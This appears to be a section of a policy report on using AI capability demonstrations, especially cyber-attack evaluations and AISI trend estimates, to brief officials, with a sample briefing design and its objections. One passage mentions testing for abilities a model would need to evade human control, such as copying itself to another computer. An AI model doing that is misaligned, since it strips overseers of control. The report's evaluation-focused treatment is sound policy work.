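The testers can show how fast AI is changing by running the same task on models from successive years. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did this with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model attempted two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

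Testers should give each model the same computing budget. Otherwise, the newest model may do better only because it used more computation. But a small budget understates what recent models can do. AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as much computation as testers usually allow. Testers should therefore also run the newest model with a much larger budget and report that result separately.

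The official also needs a trend from a larger set of tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete four times out of five, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, based on tasks that models complete half the time.

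Doubling times mean little to most people, so it is better to convert them into the length of task a model could manage in a year. If the best model today can manage one-hour tasks, the best model in a year would manage tasks of 2.8 hours with a doubling time of eight months, 4.3 hours with 5.7 months and 5.9 hours with 4.7 months. A fair summary would be "probably three to six hours, but it could be outside that range". AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, which makes the newest models' abilities especially hard to measure.

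Before she sees any results, the official should write down which result would change her mind and by how much. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that, within a year, a model anyone can download will reliably find a certain kind of flaw. She says she would raise this to 50% if today's best model succeeds in at least five of ten attempts, and lower it to 10% if it does not. She thinks the model has a 25% chance of reaching five. Her answers are consistent because the weighted average of the two revised estimates equals her original one (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%). If she had planned to stay at 20% after a failure, the average would have been 27.5%, and the specialist could have pointed out that she was planning to learn only from a success.

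People do not always change their beliefs in the way they said they would, as the biosecurity specialists' forecasts suggested. But if an official has written down what she expects, she can't easily tell herself afterwards that she had expected the result all along.

### A 60-minute briefing on cybersecurity

Two weeks before the briefing, our official chooses a program that her staff know well, and the staff plant a serious flaw in a copy of it. Testers from a public institute, who are not told where the flaw is, put the copy on an isolated machine and give it to three models released about a year apart. Each model gets ten attempts. The department's usual scanning software checks the same copy so that the official can see whether AI adds anything.

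| Minutes | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Everyone answers five questions in writing, without discussion, and notes which result would change their mind | Records what people believe before they see the results |
| 8–15 | The specialist explains the flaw and what counts as finding it | Fixes the claim in advance |
| 15–28 | The official draws a number from one to ten, and everyone watches a shortened recording of that attempt by the newest model | Prevents the presenter from choosing the best attempt |
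| 28–36 | The testers show the results of all 30 attempts side by side, with the scanner's result | Shows failures and progress |
| 36–44 | The specialist presents the wider trend and its uncertainty | Connects the test to next year's models |
| 44–54 | The department's security staff explain how quickly they could fix such a flaw and what else an attacker would need | Connects the ability to the risk |
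| 54–60 | Everyone answers the same questions again | Measures any change |

Suppose the oldest model found the flaw in none of its ten attempts, the next in two and the newest in six, while the scanner missed it. The specialist should explain that six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The specialist should also point out that all the attempts involved one flaw in one program, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the department's software.

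The official's answers might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of ten attempts will the newest model find the flaw? | 2 | 6 (the result) |
| How likely is it that, within a year, a model anyone can download will find this flaw in at least half of its attempts? | 20% | 50% |
| How likely is it that an attack will stop one of the department's public services for more than a day in the next year? | 4% | 5% |
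| How much of an extra $1 million would you spend on fixing flaws faster? | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| How likely is it that a flood will close the department's data centre in the next year? | 1% | 1% |

She updated her beliefs as she had said she would. Her estimate of the risk of an attack hardly rose, which may be reasonable if her staff can fix flaws quickly. The question about floods is a check. The briefing contained no evidence about floods, so if that answer had also risen, the session might simply have made her more anxious.

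The testers can settle the second question a year later by running the same test on the best downloadable model, if they have kept the program secret. This matters because a briefing can make people more confident without making them more accurate. At the Harvard event on AI risk, Kestin and Soares found that people raised their estimates and became more confident in them, and that newcomers gained the most confidence.

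Everyone should answer the questions again after a month, to see whether the changes last. If the institute plans to brief many departments, it can draw lots to decide which go first, and ask the others the same questions while they wait. It should assign whole departments rather than individual officials, because colleagues talk to each other. Zelizer found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed responded nearly 80% as much as if he had briefed them directly.

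### Dangers that nobody can show

No responsible tester would show a model helping someone make a dangerous virus. A controlled trial with harmless materials, such as Active Site's, is the closest substitute. But such trials take months, and the models may be out of date before the results appear. The trials also need many participants if success is rare, and a harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one.

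Incident reports describe events that happened outside a test. July's incident at Hugging Face seems to have alarmed the White House partly for this reason. But reports come too late to prevent the first disaster, and companies may not notice or disclose their failures. The reports also rarely include how often a system ran without trouble, so officials can't calculate a failure rate from them.

Evaluations by public institutes are quicker than trials and cover more than incidents do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in areas important to national security and public safety. Such tests can reveal a change before it harms anyone. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. An official still has to trust the institute about how hard the exercises were. AISI's simulated company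 networks are also small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected bank.

Demonstrations cannot directly show a danger that does not exist yet, such as an AI system that could evade all human control. Testers can look for abilities that such a system would need, like copying itself to another computer. Officials should decide in advance what they would do if a model passed a test for one of these abilities, because a model's failure today is only weak evidence about what models will be able to do in two years.

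Legislators have a similar problem even with dangers that already exist. In a slide presentation, Wagstaff (2026) listed what the current US Congress had passed on AI by February. The list included a ban on publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated, and new defence bodies to assess AI models and their risks, but no general safety rules for releasing frontier models. In the two years a law might take to pass, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

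A legislator who writes rules for the model she saw demonstrated may therefore regulate something obsolete. One solution is a law that takes effect when any model reaches a set score on a public institute's test. But a bad test would produce a bad rule, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below that score. The law would need to let the institute change the test without a new vote.

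### Objections

A demonstration could be used to manipulate officials. This is a serious worry because evidence from drug marketing shows that skilled visitors can persuade doctors of bad advice as well as good. Written evidence doesn't avoid the problem, since a writer also chooses what to include. A better safeguard is for the institute to commit to briefing the official whatever the test finds, even if the newest model fails all ten times.

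The presenter should also avoid asking officials for their support. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a campaign that began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to back a public statement about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI treats a public stance as verifiable evidence that a politician understands the problem. But a politician can sign without understanding the statement, or understand the argument and reject it. Campaigners are entitled to seek signatures, but a public institute that did so would lose the independence that makes its briefings useful.

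Measuring the effect of briefings raises ethical questions. Zelizer gave legislators accurate information, with the approval of their leaders and the bills' sponsors, but did not tell them that he would later study their public records. The official in our example gives private answers about her beliefs, so she should know who will see them and be free not to answer.

Another objection is that demonstrations favour dangers that look dramatic. A presenter can show a forged voice or a software flaw in a few minutes, but not the gradual loss of skills in an agency that relies on AI, or the slow concentration of power in a few companies. Better demonstrations won't remove this bias. An institute can reduce it by choosing which risks to cover before it knows which are easy to demonstrate, and by giving the slower ones as much time. Toma and Bell's results suggest presenting the risks side by side,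 with the expected harm in the same units. Officials who then give cybersecurity a higher priority will at least see which other risks they are ranking lower.

Officials could also stop listening after repeated alarms. Someone who has seen five frightening demonstrations and no disaster may ignore the sixth, and that would be partly justified if the presenters had implied that disaster was close. Forecasts with specific dates help because officials can check whether the warnings were accurate, and presenters have to admit when they were not. Holding fewer briefings would help too, but AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in one winter, so a yearly briefing could leave officials badly out of date. The institute could send a one-page update every few months and call a meeting only when a model passes a threshold set by the officials.
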